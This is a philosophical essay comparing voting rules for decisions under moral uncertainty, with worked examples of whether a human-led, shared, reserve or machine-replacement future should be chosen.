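The two-view case has no such margin. With 55% credence in H > S > R and 45% in R > S > H, the scores are 1.10 for the human-led future, 1.00 for the shared future and 0.90 for replacement. Both theories rank the shared future second, so it scores exactly 1 whatever the credences are. Replacement wins once the theory that favors it has more than 50% credence. The extra protection in the four-option case therefore comes from the particular rankings, and someone with different theories might not have it.

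MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the issue with a tennis tournament. One player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another loses to her by two points and beats everybody else in straight sets. The Borda count favours the second player because it adds up the margins. At 55% credence in the total welfare view, replacement is like the first player and beats each rival by 55% to 45%. The reserve is like the second, losing to replacement by that margin but beating both other options by about 64% to 36%. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which player deserves to win, and they claim only that a good rule needn't choose the first.

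The protection is much firmer when theories with more than half the credence rank replacement last. One form of the Borda score counts the options ranked below an option and subtracts those ranked above it. In this form, an option's score is the sum of its margins against each rival, where a margin is the credence in theories that rank the option higher minus the credence in theories that rank it lower. Replacement loses to every rival, so its score is negative. Because all the scores add up to zero, some other option must have a positive score, and replacement can't win. In the original case, replacement's score is 3 × (0.35 − 0.65) = −0.90.

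*Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Okamoto and Sakai that the Borda count is the only method awarding points by position that never picks an option that loses to each of its rivals. This is probably the best reason to think of the Borda count as a protection against extinction. But the guarantee applies only if replacement loses to every other option on the list, so adding an even worse option for replacement to beat would remove the guarantee.

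### Why a very unlikely theory can't take over

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory's influence depends on its stakes as well as on a person's credence in it. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a theory that assigns replacement a value of a million, while her other theories, on the same scale, assign every option a value between 0 and 100. The unlikely theory contributes 10,000 to replacement's expected choiceworthiness, while the others together contribute at most 99 to any option's. She would have to choose replacement despite being 99% confident that the theory is false.

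A Borda count uses only rankings, so the million doesn't affect the result. With four options, a theory with 1% credence can add at most 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 to an option's score. If we add this theory to the four-option case and reduce the other credences to make room, the shared future still leads the reserve by about 0.29 before the new theory's points. The new theory can shift that lead by at most 0.03, so it can't change the winner. It could change the winner only if two options were almost level, as the shared future and the reserve are when the total welfare view has about 49.6% credence.

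This cap limits a theory on which machine bliss is worth any sacrifice, but it equally limits one on which human extinction is incomparably bad. It also applies to each theory separately, so twenty theories with 1% credence each that all rank replacement first together have as much influence as one theory with 20%. MacAskill and colleagues would not use the cap to limit a theory whose stakes could be compared with those of the others.

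### Updating Consistency

Ordering the retrial also wins under pairwise majority, so the Judge case alone can't show that the Borda count is better. In another example from the paper, a manager is choosing between three job applicants, with 30% credence in A > B > C, 30% in B > C > A and 40% in C > A > B. There is no pairwise winner, because each applicant beats one rival and loses to the other. The rankings are rotated versions of each other, so it seems natural to follow the most credible one, and the Borda count does pick C. Pairwise majority needs an additional rule. A simple one, the Simpson–Kramer method, picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest, which is also C.

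MacAskill and colleagues reject rules of this kind because they violate a condition called Updating Consistency. The condition applies when option A is more appropriate than option B and a certain theory also ranks A higher. If the decision-maker becomes more confident in that theory, and reduces her other credences in proportion, A should still be more appropriate than B. It would be perverse if new support for a theory made the recommendation worse by that theory's own standards.

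In one example, a military commander named Jane has to get aid to a distant town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, bomb an ammunition factory to limit the fighting, go in moderately armed, or go in heavily armed. Her credence in the strictest theory about killing starts at 1/16 and rises to 5/20 after she hears arguments for it.

| Moral view | Before | After | Ranking |
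|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital > factory > moderate arms > heavy arms |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms > hospital > factory > moderate arms |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms > hospital > moderate arms > factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory > moderate arms > heavy arms > hospital |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | moderate arms > heavy arms > factory > hospital |

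At first, the Simpson–Kramer method picks heavy arms, whose worst defeat is to moderate arms, by 4/16. The strictest theory ranks moderate arms first, so giving it more credence deepens that defeat to 8/20. The theory also ranks the hospital last, which cuts the factory's worst defeat from 6/16 to 2/20. The method therefore switches from heavy arms to bombing the factory, even though Jane has only become more confident in a theory that ranks heavy arms above bombing the factory.

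Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that an analogous problem can arise in elections under every rule, including the Simpson–Kramer method, that always elects a pairwise majority winner when there is one. Adding a voter who agrees exactly with an existing voter can make the outcome worse for both of them.

Under the Borda count, giving more credence to a theory can't move the recommendation to an option that theory ranks lower. An option's lead over a rival is the credence-weighted average of its leads under each theory, so if A already leads B, adding weight to a theory that ranks A above B can't reverse the lead. In Jane's case, the Borda winner changes from bombing the hospital to heavy arms, which the strictest theory ranks higher. In the four-option case, more credence in the total welfare view moves the recommendation from the shared future to the reserve and then to replacement, and that view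 ranks each option above the one before. More credence in the rights view, which ranks replacement last, can't help replacement overtake any other option.

This is a real advantage for someone who expects to keep learning about ethics, but it is less clear how much it should count. Jane's case needs four options and five theories, and the failure appears only when we compare two states of mind. Someone could think a rule gives the best answer for each set of credences and accept that comparing those answers occasionally gives an odd result. In *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a different pairwise method that he says mostly avoids the force of the objection. First-choice voting also satisfies Updating Consistency, so the condition alone can't establish the Borda count.

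### Cancellation and the middle option

A scoring rule gives each option a fixed number of points for its place in each theory's ranking, multiplies those points by the credence in that theory, and adds them up. First-choice voting is a scoring rule that gives points only for first place. MacAskill and colleagues report that, among the plausible, commonly discussed voting systems, only scoring rules satisfy the voting equivalent of Updating Consistency. Requiring every place to be worth more than the one below it excludes first-choice voting but still allows many other scoring rules. For example, the gap between first and second place could be worth three times as much as the gap between third and fourth.

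The Borda count is the only scoring rule that satisfies a condition called Cancellation. Under this condition, if for every pair of options the decision-maker thinks each is as likely as the other to be better, then all the options are equally appropriate.

In the two-view case, suppose the decision-maker divides her credence equally between H > S > R and R > S > H. She is then evenly split on every pair, so Cancellation makes the three options equally appropriate. On this principle, choosing the shared future is no better than ending humanity or keeping people in sole charge. This is awkward, because many people would think the shared future should win, since it is certain not to be the worst option.

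A medical example in *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) seems to support them. Susan, a doctor, thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition completely but kills a patient with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost completely cures both. On a scale where a full cure is worth 100 and death 0, the third drug is worth 99 either way. Giving either of the others would be reckless. But if we treat the two diagnoses as voters, both rank the third drug second and they rank the other two in opposite orders, so a Borda count gives a three-way tie.

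The example is less damaging than it looks, because it depends on the third drug being worth 99. If the drug were worth 1 instead, it would still be in the middle of both rankings, but Susan should gamble on one of the others. She can't tell from the rankings alone which situation she is in. Someone who feels sure that the shared future should win the two-view case may be assuming that it is nearly as good as each theory's top-ranked option, but an ordinal theory contains no information about how close options are in value.

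A person could still prefer a safe middle ranking for its own sake. MacAskill and colleagues call this the ordinal equivalent of risk aversion and reply that it is inconsistent with their view of other cases, where they maximise expected choiceworthiness. That rule is risk-neutral, and they think someone who is risk-neutral in those cases should be risk-neutral about rankings too.

That reply isn't fully convincing. Risk neutrality about choiceworthiness means counting equal gains in choiceworthiness equally. To extend this to rankings, we have to treat the step from third place to second as equal to the step from second to first, but an ordinal theory doesn't make them equal. Someone could accept risk neutrality wherever choiceworthiness comes in amounts and still have no opinion about how to score places in a ranking.

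How easily replacement wins depends heavily on the scoring. Each of these rules satisfies Updating Consistency, and the table gives the credence in the total welfare view at which replacement starts to win the four-option case under each one.

| Points for first, second, third and fourth place | Replacement wins above |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (first-choice voting) | 29.3% |
| 3, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 45.4% |
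| 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda count) | 58.3% |
| 3, 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 78.3% |

The second rule rewards first places heavily and lets replacement win even when the theories that hold most of the decision-maker's credence rank it last. The last rule penalises last places heavily and blocks replacement even when she thinks it is more than three times as likely to be best as not. Cancellation selects the Borda count, which lies between these two rules. Someone who rejects cancellation to secure more protection for humanity should have a reason for the heavier penalty that she would also accept if human survival were ranked last.

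### Young's theorem

In 1974 H. Peyton Young showed that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, without assuming in advance that it must be a scoring rule. Goto and Nakada set them out:

- Neutrality: renaming the options makes no difference.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters each support the same result, so do the groups combined.
- Faithfulness: with a single voter, the result follows that voter's ranking.
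- Cancellation: if every pair of options is tied, so is the whole vote.

The voters in the theorem are people with one vote each, but each percentage point of credence can be treated as a voter. The four-option case is then an election with 100 voters, of whom 27 have the rights view's ranking, 25 the common-sense view's, and so on. Consistency is hard to reject. It means that if a person's rights-based theories taken together favour the shared future over replacement, and so do her welfare-based theories taken together, all her theories combined should favour it too. Neutrality is harder to accept for anyone who thinks extinction deserves special treatment, because it ignores whether an option is irreversible. Replacement does badly under the Borda count only because of where the theories rank it, and human survival would do just as badly if they ranked that last.

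*A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) gives a short proof of a closely related result that shows how much Cancellation contributes. The proof combines any set of weighted rankings with a copy in which every ranking is reversed. Each pair of options is then exactly tied, so by Cancellation all the options are level. If the original set put A above B, the reversed copy must put B above A, since otherwise Consistency would put A ahead in the combined set.

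Next, if two sets of rankings had the same margin between every pair of options but gave different results for some pair, we could combine one set with the mirror image of the other. All the margins would cancel, so the options should be level, but Consistency would put one ahead. The result can therefore depend only on the pairwise margins. This already excludes first-choice voting, which gives different results for rankings with identical margins.

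It then follows, with Neutrality, that how a single ranking compares A and B can't depend on how it orders two other options relative to each other. The last condition, which replaces Faithfulness in this version, is that an option already ahead of another stays ahead if it rises against a third. Within a single ranking, the option that beats more rivals therefore does better, and Consistency extends this to the whole vote. The last condition is needed because the others would also allow a reversed Borda count, which chooses the option with the lowest score.

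However, Goto and Nakada cite a 1978 result by Young and Levenglick that no voting rule can both satisfy Consistency in this sense and always choose the pairwise majority winner, so someone who finds both compelling has to give one up.

### Maskin's theorem

The Borda count violates Arrow's condition that the choice between two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. Maskin argues that the condition is too strict, because where a voter ranks other options can be evidence of how strongly they prefer one of the two to the other.

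In Maskin's example, 55% of voters rank y > x > z and 45% rank x > z > y. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x gets 245 points, y 210 and z 145. If the 45% change their ranking to x > y > z, y wins with 255 points to 245 for x, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Maskin thinks this is reasonable. When the 45% ranked z between x and y, they probably saw a wide gap between the two, and when they moved z below both, there was less reason to think so. The example also shows how much the Borda count can favour a strong minority, since y loses the first vote with 55% of the first places.

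Maskin proves the inference under an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that an observer has no information about which options are likely to be valued more than others. The expected gap in how much a voter values two options is then larger when the voter ranks a third between them. Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's condition with a weaker one, under which the result between two options may depend only on how each voter ranks them and how many other options the voter places between them. This still rules out first-choice voting and the vote splitting that let Trump win.

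The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition along with six others:

- it works for any combination of rankings
- it treats all voters alike
- it treats all options alike
- raising an option in someone's ranking never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour
- if separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, the option at the top of it also wins when they vote together
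- the results don't jump when the proportions of voters change slightly

Almost every voting rule in use satisfies nearly all of these, so Maskin thinks the weaker independence condition is what distinguishes the Borda count. His requirement about groups is also much weaker than Young's Consistency, so his theorem is more useful against someone who rejects Young's conditions.

One premise of the theorem is that all voters are treated alike. If each theory were one voter, this would rule out giving more weight to more credible theories. The premise allows such weighting if each percentage point of credence is a voter instead. Each point must then count the same whichever theory it belongs to, so a theory cannot get extra weight for having higher stakes. Anyone who thinks stakes should matter will therefore reject this premise.

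The exchangeability assumption is also less natural here than in an election. Maskin imagines a society that adopts a voting rule long before it knows what it will vote on. A person deciding whether humanity should survive knows the options, and may have good reason to think one gap in a ranking is far wider than another. Even under exchangeability, an observer can't tell whether the gap between first and second place is larger than that between second and third. The Borda count's equal steps come from all the conditions combined, not from evidence that the gaps are equal. The theorem also assumes strict rankings, but ties are common among theories that judge a gentle replacement. Maskin conjectures that the theorem extends to ties.

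Maskin notes that the conditions together imply an unstated exchange rate: one voter who ranks x two places above y exactly offsets two voters who rank y one place above x. In the four-option case, the welfare view that forbids killing ranks the reserve three places above replacement, and the total welfare view ranks replacement one place above the reserve. A 13% credence in the first view therefore offsets 39% in the second, which is most of the reason the reserve beats replacement until 58.3%. A decision-maker who doesn't accept that exchange rate has little reason to resist replacement once she is more than 50% confident that it is best. Below 50%, she doesn't need the exchange rate, because replacement loses to every other option in pairwise comparisons.

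## The case for pairwise majority and approval voting

With four options, the Borda count lets 13% credence in a theory that ranks the reserve three places above replacement offset 39% credence in one that ranks replacement one place above the reserve. Tarsney (2019) objects to this kind of trade-off. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, but the Borda count treats every step in the ranking as equally large, which adds distances that aren't part of the theory.

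The rights view, for example, ranks the human-led future first, followed by the shared future, the reserve and replacement. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit that ranking, but so do 10, 9, 8 and 0, or 10, 2, 1 and 0. In his doctoral thesis, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), Tarsney had already argued that the Borda count is arbitrary unless the rankings reflect hidden amounts of choiceworthiness. But a theory with hidden amounts isn't really ordinal, and without them the equal steps represent nothing. The choice of steps also greatly affects the result. If the theories opposed to replacement keep their relative shares, replacement wins the four-option case when credence in the total welfare view is above about 36% with scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0, but only when it is above about 89% with 10, 9, 8 and 0.

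A defender of the Borda count could reply that it doesn't need to measure how far apart two options are. *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring 2018) describes it as an equally weighted average of an option's support against each of its rivals. The shared future has 73% of the credence against the human-led future, 52% against the reserve and 65% against replacement, which averages 63.3%. Multiplying that average by the three rivals gives its Borda score of 1.90.

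That answers the charge of inventing distances, but it doesn't explain the equal weights. A choice between the reserve and replacement still depends on where each theory ranks two other options, and it isn't obvious why it should. Nehring himself thinks the equal weights make the Borda count unreliable, because the result depends too much on which other options are on the list.

Pairwise majority doesn't need to assume how much one place in a ranking is worth relative to another. When two options are compared, a theory with 13% credence gets 13% of the vote, whether it ranks them next to each other or at opposite ends. The rule does assume that a theory's mild and strong preferences deserve equal weight, which an ordinal theory doesn't imply. But the Borda count makes that assumption too, so pairwise majority still adds fewer assumptions to the theories.

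### Pairwise majority in the four-option case

The shared future is the pairwise majority winner, beating the human-led future by 73% to 27%, the reserve by 52% to 48% and replacement by 65% to 35%. It also wins the Borda count. The two rules put different options second, because the human-led future beats the reserve by 52% to 48% but has a lower Borda score.

The four options form a spectrum from most human control to least: human-led future, shared future, reserve, replacement. Each theory has a favourite option and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that voters with such rankings never produce a cycle, and that the pairwise winner is the median voter's favourite. Counting from the human-led end, the rights view has 27% of the credence, and adding the common-sense view brings the total to 52%. The common-sense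 view is therefore the median voter, and its favourite, the shared future, is the pairwise winner.

The margin is narrow. If the total welfare view rises above 37.5%, with the other theories shrinking in proportion, the rights and common-sense views together fall below half and the reserve wins. If the total welfare view rises above 50%, replacement wins.

| Credence in total welfare view | Pairwise majority | Borda count |
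|---|---|---|
| 35% | Shared future | Shared future |
| 45% | Protected reserve | Shared future |
| 55% | Replacement | Protected reserve |
| 60% | Replacement | Replacement |

At 55% credence in the total welfare view, replacement beats every rival by 55% to 45% in pairwise votes. The Borda count still picks the reserve, by 1.73 to 1.65, because the theories opposed to replacement rank it well below the reserve. The Borda count protects human survival and human control up to a higher credence in the total welfare view than pairwise majority voting does. But the extra protection for survival, between 50% and 58.3%, depends entirely on the exchange rate that Tarsney rejects. Someone who adopts the Borda count because it protects human survival in that range is choosing the rule for its result.

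With other theories, pairwise majority can protect humanity where the Borda count doesn't. Suppose the options are a human-led future, replacement, and an empty world with no minds at all. The decision-maker has credence in three views:

- 55% in a view that wants people in charge but prefers happy machines to nobody: human-led future > replacement > empty world
- 30% in a view that puts avoiding suffering first and expects the machines not to suffer: replacement > empty world > human-led future
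- 15% in a similar view that expects the machines to suffer, though less than people do: empty world > replacement > human-led future

The human-led future beats each rival by 55% to 45% in pairwise votes, but replacement wins the Borda count by 1.30 points to 1.10, because theories with most of the credence rank it second and none rank it last. An option that is more likely than not to be the best always wins under pairwise majority but can lose to a compromise under the Borda count, as the human-led future does here to replacement, which means human extinction.

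### Cycles and the Simpson–Kramer method

The manager with three job applicants faces a cycle, in which every option loses to some other. In the full case, which MacAskill and colleagues call Hiring Decision, the applicants are a single mother with no other prospects of work, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. The manager, Jason, has these credences:

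- 30% in a virtue theory that puts compassion first: mother > graduate > young man
- 30% in a non-consequentialist theory that goes by qualifications: graduate > young man > mother
- 40% in a consequentialist theory that looks to the benefit to society: young man > mother > graduate

By Jason's credence, the mother beats the graduate 70% to 30%, the graduate beats the young man 60% to 40%, and the young man beats the mother 70% to 30%. Whomever he hires, most of his credence is in theories that prefer a particular other candidate.

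The Simpson–Kramer method gives the young man the job, because his only defeat is by 20 percentage points and the other two candidates each lose a contest by 40. Condorcet's own method for three candidates also chooses him, because it drops the weakest of the three majorities, here the graduate's win over the young man, and follows the other two. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) notes that many modern pairwise methods agree with Condorcet's in this case, but that he gave only a vague outline for four or more candidates.

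With four options, the Simpson–Kramer method can fail badly to protect against replacement. Suppose theories with 55% of the credence rank replacement last and theories with 45% rank it first. Within each camp, a third of the credence ranks the three forms of human survival H > S > P, a third S > P > H, and a third P > H > S. Each form of survival then loses one contest by about 67% to 33%. Replacement loses all three of its contests, but only by 55% to 45%, so its worst defeat is the smallest and the method picks it. The Borda count can't fail in this way, because it never picks an option that loses to every rival.

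The fault lies in this particular method, which MacAskill and colleagues use as their example because it is simple. They think two more complicated pairwise methods are better. One of them, ranked pairs, accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. In this case, it puts replacement last.

### The uncovered set

Tarsney's alternative to the Borda count is a pairwise rule called the McKelvey uncovered set, after the political scientist Richard McKelvey. It replaces an ordinary pairwise win with a more demanding relation, called covering. Option x covers option y if:

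- x beats y
- every option that beats x also beats y
- every option that ties with x beats or ties with y

The rule permits any option that no other option covers. *Uncovered Sets*, a working paper from the University of Rochester, compares McKelvey's definition with two others that differ from it only in how they handle ties. Without ties, all three are equivalent to the definition on Electowiki's *Uncovered set* page, under which x covers y if everything that beats x also beats y. Rejecting a covered option is easy to defend, because the option that covers it beats both it and everything it beats.

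In the four-option case, the shared future beats each of the other three options, so it covers them and is the only permitted choice. The same is true of any option that beats every other by pairwise majority, so once the total welfare view has 55% of the credence, the uncovered set contains only replacement.

The rule differs from ordinary pairwise majority when there is a cycle. In the Hiring Decision, the young man beats the mother but doesn't cover her, because he loses to the graduate, whom she beats. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so Jason may hire any of the three. The uncovered set depends only on who wins each contest, not on the margin, so it doesn't favour the young man even though the theory that ranks him first has the most credence.

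It does guarantee some protection. An option that loses to every rival is always covered, so the rule never permits replacement when theories with more than half the credence rank it last. The guarantee lapses if some of those theories rank something else last. Take these credences over three options:

- 40% in a rights view: human-led future > shared future > replacement
- 35% in a view that expects people in charge to exploit the machines: shared future > replacement > human-led future
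- 25% in a welfare view that expects people and machines to fight if they share power: replacement > human-led future > shared future

The human-led future beats the shared future by 65% to 35%, the shared future beats replacement by 75% to 25%, and replacement beats the human-led future by 60% to 40%. No option covers another, so Tarsney's rule permits all three. The decision-maker could still choose survival, but the rule gives her no reason to prefer it to replacement. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the human-led future, because its only defeat is the narrowest of the three. The Borda count picks the shared future, which scores 1.10, against 1.05 for the human-led future and 0.85 for replacement.

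### When more credence in a theory makes its outcome worse

The main objection to pairwise rules is that they violate Updating Consistency. In the case of Jane, a military commander, raising her credence in the theory that is strictest about killing changes the Simpson–Kramer method's choice from heavy arms to bombing the factory, even though that theory ranks bombing lower. MacAskill and colleagues add that the better pairwise methods, including ranked pairs, make the same switch. Moulin's theorem implies that every rule that always picks the pairwise majority winner can have the same problem.

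With three options, the Simpson–Kramer method never has this problem. If a theory ranks x above y, then either x is its first choice or y is its last. If x is first, more credence in the theory helps x in all of x's contests, at least as much as it helps y in any of y's contests. If y is last, the extra credence doesn't help y. So y can't overtake x in either case.

The problem can't arise in the four-option case either, as long as the theories keep their rankings. The options lie on a spectrum, and the pairwise winner is the median theory's favourite. More credence in a theory can only move the median towards that theory's favourite, and the theory ranks each option along the way above the one before. Someone whose theories fit this pattern can use pairwise majority without worrying about Moulin's theorem.

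Jane's theories don't fit it. The strictest theory starts with 1 of 16 equal shares of her credence and ends with 5 of 20, while the other theories keep their 15 shares. The table shows the number of shares on each side of every contest.

| Contest | Before (16 shares) | After (20 shares) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital against factory | 11–5 | 11–9 |
| Hospital against moderate arms | 11–5 | 11–9 |
| Hospital against heavy arms | 5–11 | 5–15 |
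| Factory against moderate arms | 12–4 | 12–8 |
| Factory against heavy arms | 9–7 | 9–11 |
| Moderate arms against heavy arms | 10–6 | 14–6 |

The same rankings give these Borda scores, with the number of shares in place of percentages:

| Option | Before | After, as printed in the book | After, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Factory | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Moderate arms | 19 | 28 | 31 |
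| Heavy arms | 24 | 30 | 32 |

The book's footnote mistakenly gives the strictest theory 4 shares after the change, instead of the 5 given in the text. Heavy arms wins with either number, but with 5 shares moderate arms comes second instead of third, which is closer to the theory's own ranking of moderate arms > heavy arms > factory > hospital. The error therefore makes the Borda count look slightly worse than it is.

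Tarsney replies that the objection loses most of its force against the uncovered set, and Jane's case supports him. At first, only the hospital beats the factory, and it also beats moderate arms, so the factory covers moderate arms. No other option covers anything, so Jane may choose the hospital, the factory or heavy arms.

After the change, heavy arms beats the factory. The only option that beats the hospital now also beats the factory, so the hospital covers the factory. The factory no longer covers moderate arms, because heavy arms beats the factory but loses to moderate arms. Jane may now choose the hospital, moderate arms or heavy arms. The strictest theory's favourite has replaced its third choice among the permitted options, which is an improvement by that theory's standards.

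However, Tarsney's rule avoids the objection partly by leaving some of the decision open, and Jane still has to choose something. The rule permits the hospital, the strictest theory's last choice, both before and after. If she adopts a fixed way of picking one option from the permitted set, her whole procedure will still choose the pairwise majority winner whenever there is one, so Moulin's theorem will apply to it.

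A pairwise rule can give odd results when a decision-maker's credences change. This is a minor problem if she will decide once, with settled credences. It is more serious if she plans to keep studying ethics and to follow the rule as her views change, since an argument in favour of a theory could then lead her to act against it.

### Theories that leave options unranked

The rules so far need each theory to rank all the options, but some theories don't provide a ranking. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney describes an extreme libertarian view on which morality consists only of prohibitions that nobody may ever break. This view only sorts options into permissible and impermissible. He finds it plausible that every moral theory must do at least this much, because the point of a moral theory is to guide choices.

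Other theories rank only some pairs of options. A rights view might hold that a shared future respects the machines' rights but weakens people's rights somewhat, without giving a way to weigh one against the other. It could then rank the human-led future above the reserve, and all three forms of survival above replacement, but leave the shared future unranked against the human-led future and the reserve. Leaving two options unranked is different from ranking them equal. If two options were equal, a slight improvement to one would make it better than the other, but a slightly improved shared future might still be impossible to compare with the reserve.

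The Borda count can't represent this view accurately. If each option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, the human-led future gets 2, the shared future 1, the reserve 0 and replacement −3. These scores put the shared future between the human-led future and the reserve, although the theory doesn't.

Under pairwise majority, a theory can abstain from comparisons it doesn't judge, but abstentions can produce cycles. If the rights view has these gaps in the four-option case, the shared future beats the human-led future by 73% to 0%, the human-led future beats the reserve by 52% to 48%, and the reserve beats the shared future by 48% to 25%. Replacement still loses to all three by 65% to 35%. The uncovered set therefore excludes replacement and permits the three options in which humanity survives, so the gaps leave the question of human control unsettled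 but don't put human survival at risk. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the reserve, whose only defeat is by four points.

The philosopher Lee Elkin argued in 2024 that a version of the Borda count extended to handle incomplete rankings fails, and recommended approval voting instead. Each theory approves any number of options, and the option whose approving theories have the most combined credence wins. A theory can approve both the shared future and the reserve without comparing them. Elkin also sees the rule's simplicity as a practical advantage.

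### What a theory approves

Whether replacement wins under approval voting depends on what counts as approval. If a theory approves every option it permits, the rights view, the common-sense view and the welfare view that forbids killing might each approve all three forms of survival. If a theory approves only its favourite, approval voting becomes first-choice voting, and replacement wins with 35%.

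Tarsney points out that we can divide the options in any ranking into permissible and impermissible ones by counting only the top-ranked options as permissible. Standard forms of utilitarianism accept this, since they require people to bring about the best available outcome. Rights-based theories usually permit many options, as long as nobody's rights are violated. The table assumes that the total welfare view approves only replacement, and varies which other theories are permissive.

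| Theories that approve every form of survival | Human-led | Shared | Reserve | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three that rank replacement last | 65% | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Rights view only | 27% | 52% | 40% | 35% |
| Common-sense view only | 52% | 25% | 38% | 35% |
| Welfare view that forbids killing only | 40% | 38% | 13% | 35% |
| None | 27% | 25% | 13% | 35% |

One permissive theory is enough to stop replacement, even the one with only 13% of the credence. This protection is firmer than the contrast between 65% and 35% suggests, because at least one of the three theories is likely to permit more than its favourite option. But the decision-maker can't get this protection just by defining approval generously. Before she counts approvals, she has to work out from the rights view itself whether it permits a reserve run by machines.

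Approval voting does much less to protect human control. When all three theories are permissive, the three forms of survival tie, although theories with 52% of the credence rank the shared future above the reserve. Approval voting ignores this and everything else the theories imply about the order of permissible options. Someone with complete rankings could break the tie by pairwise majority, which picks the shared future, but then who runs the world would depend on a pairwise rule.

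If the other three theories are permissive, replacement wins once the total welfare view has more than 50% of the credence, the same threshold as under pairwise majority. But if the total welfare view is also permissive, requiring only a nearly optimal outcome, it might approve the reserve, provided the reserve used few enough resources. Every theory would then approve the reserve, and replacement couldn't beat it at any credence short of certainty.

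## The case for counting stakes as well as ranks

The Borda count, pairwise majority and first-choice voting give a theory the same influence whether it ranks one option slightly above another or counts the other as an atrocity. Suppose the decision-maker has 55% credence in a view that ranks replacement first, the shared future second and the human-led future third, with only small differences between them. She has 45% credence in a view that reverses this ranking and counts human extinction as the gravest of all wrongs. Replacement gets a Borda score of 1.10, the shared future 1.00 and the human-led future 0.90. Replacement also wins under the other two rules, since 55% is a majority. Under any of these rules, she would end humanity to satisfy a slight preference.

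If the two views share a scale, their values might look like this:

| Option | Mild view (55%) | Grave view (45%) | Credence-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led future (H) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared future (S) | 1 | −10 | −3.95 |
| Replacement (R) | 2 | −1,000 | −448.90 |

The last column shows expected choiceworthiness, which is far lower for replacement than for the other two. Replacement is 2 points better than a human-led future on the mild view and 1,000 points worse on the grave view, but a ranking does not include either number.

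Rules that equalise influence also treat near-indifference strangely. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then in any reason to help others, and finally in the value of his own happiness. With each step, he seems to think less is at stake. But if every theory has equal influence, his views keep their full weight until he thinks nothing matters, when their weight drops to zero. Similarly, a theory that ranks H, S and R equally has no effect on a Borda count, but it would have a full vote if it favoured replacement even slightly.

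### When a small credence decides everything

Ignoring stakes also has an advantage: it keeps very unlikely theories from determining the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the right-hand room will certainly die without help. There is a 50% chance that the left-hand room's four residents are still inside.

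The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2 because going left saves two people on average. It has 1% credence in a duty-based theory, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000 because it prioritizes the person in plain danger. Weighted by credence, the average scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right even though the utilitarian theory favors going left.

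Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree their definition allows. They propose two replacements, which both assume that the theories share a scale. One is a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the credence at each extreme before averaging the rest. The other picks the option with the highest median value, and they prove that it isn't fanatical at all.

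The median achieves this by bringing back the original problem. When a theory has more than half the credence, its value for each option is the median, so replacement wins the mild-against-grave case by 2 to 1 to 0. The trimmed mean does better. If it discards 5% at each end, replacement still averages about −443, and a theory with 1% credence can no longer determine the result. But someone has to decide how much to trim, and a 5% trim would also exclude a theory with 4% credence on which extinction is uniquely terrible.

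Infinite stakes are harder still to handle. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true but has a very small credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If that theory gives lying a value of minus infinity, then lying's average value across the theories is also minus infinity. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then he can't use the averages to choose. The same problem would arise in deciding whether machines should replace humanity if one theory made killing humanity infinitely wrong and another made forgoing the machines' happiness infinitely wrong.

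Their main reply is that ordinary gambles raise the same problem, because nobody should have zero credence in an infinitely good heaven. Whatever solves the problem there should solve it here, although they don't think anyone has found a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolutist theories as ordinal and counting only their ranks. That would stop a tiny credence in such a theory from dominating, but it creates a problem for anyone worried about extinction. If a rights theory absolutely forbids killing humanity, its ranks would not show how much worse that is than its second-worst option.

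### Whether the Borda count applies to this question

The Borda count's own defenders restrict it to theories that only rank options. It can rank three options equally even when the middle one is close to the best on every theory, as with the three drugs in the example of Susan the doctor. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with equal credence in two theories. One theory assigns three options the values 10, 9 and 0, and the other assigns them 0, 90 and 100. They conclude that the Borda count misrepresents theories that assign values like these.

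The total welfare view does supply sizes, because it ranks gambles by the well-being they are expected to produce. The other theories in the four-option case are harder to classify. A rights view modelled on Kant's ethics is plausibly ordinal. Common-sense views often rank gambles in ways that break the axioms needed to derive sizes, because their supporters design them to match intuition. So by its defenders' own standards, the Borda count can't settle the four-option case on its own, because it can score the ordinal theories but something else has to represent the total welfare view.

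### Variance voting in the two-view case

Some moral theories specify how much better one option is than another but share no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting for these cases. It rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same variance, then averages the values, weighting each theory by one's credence in it.

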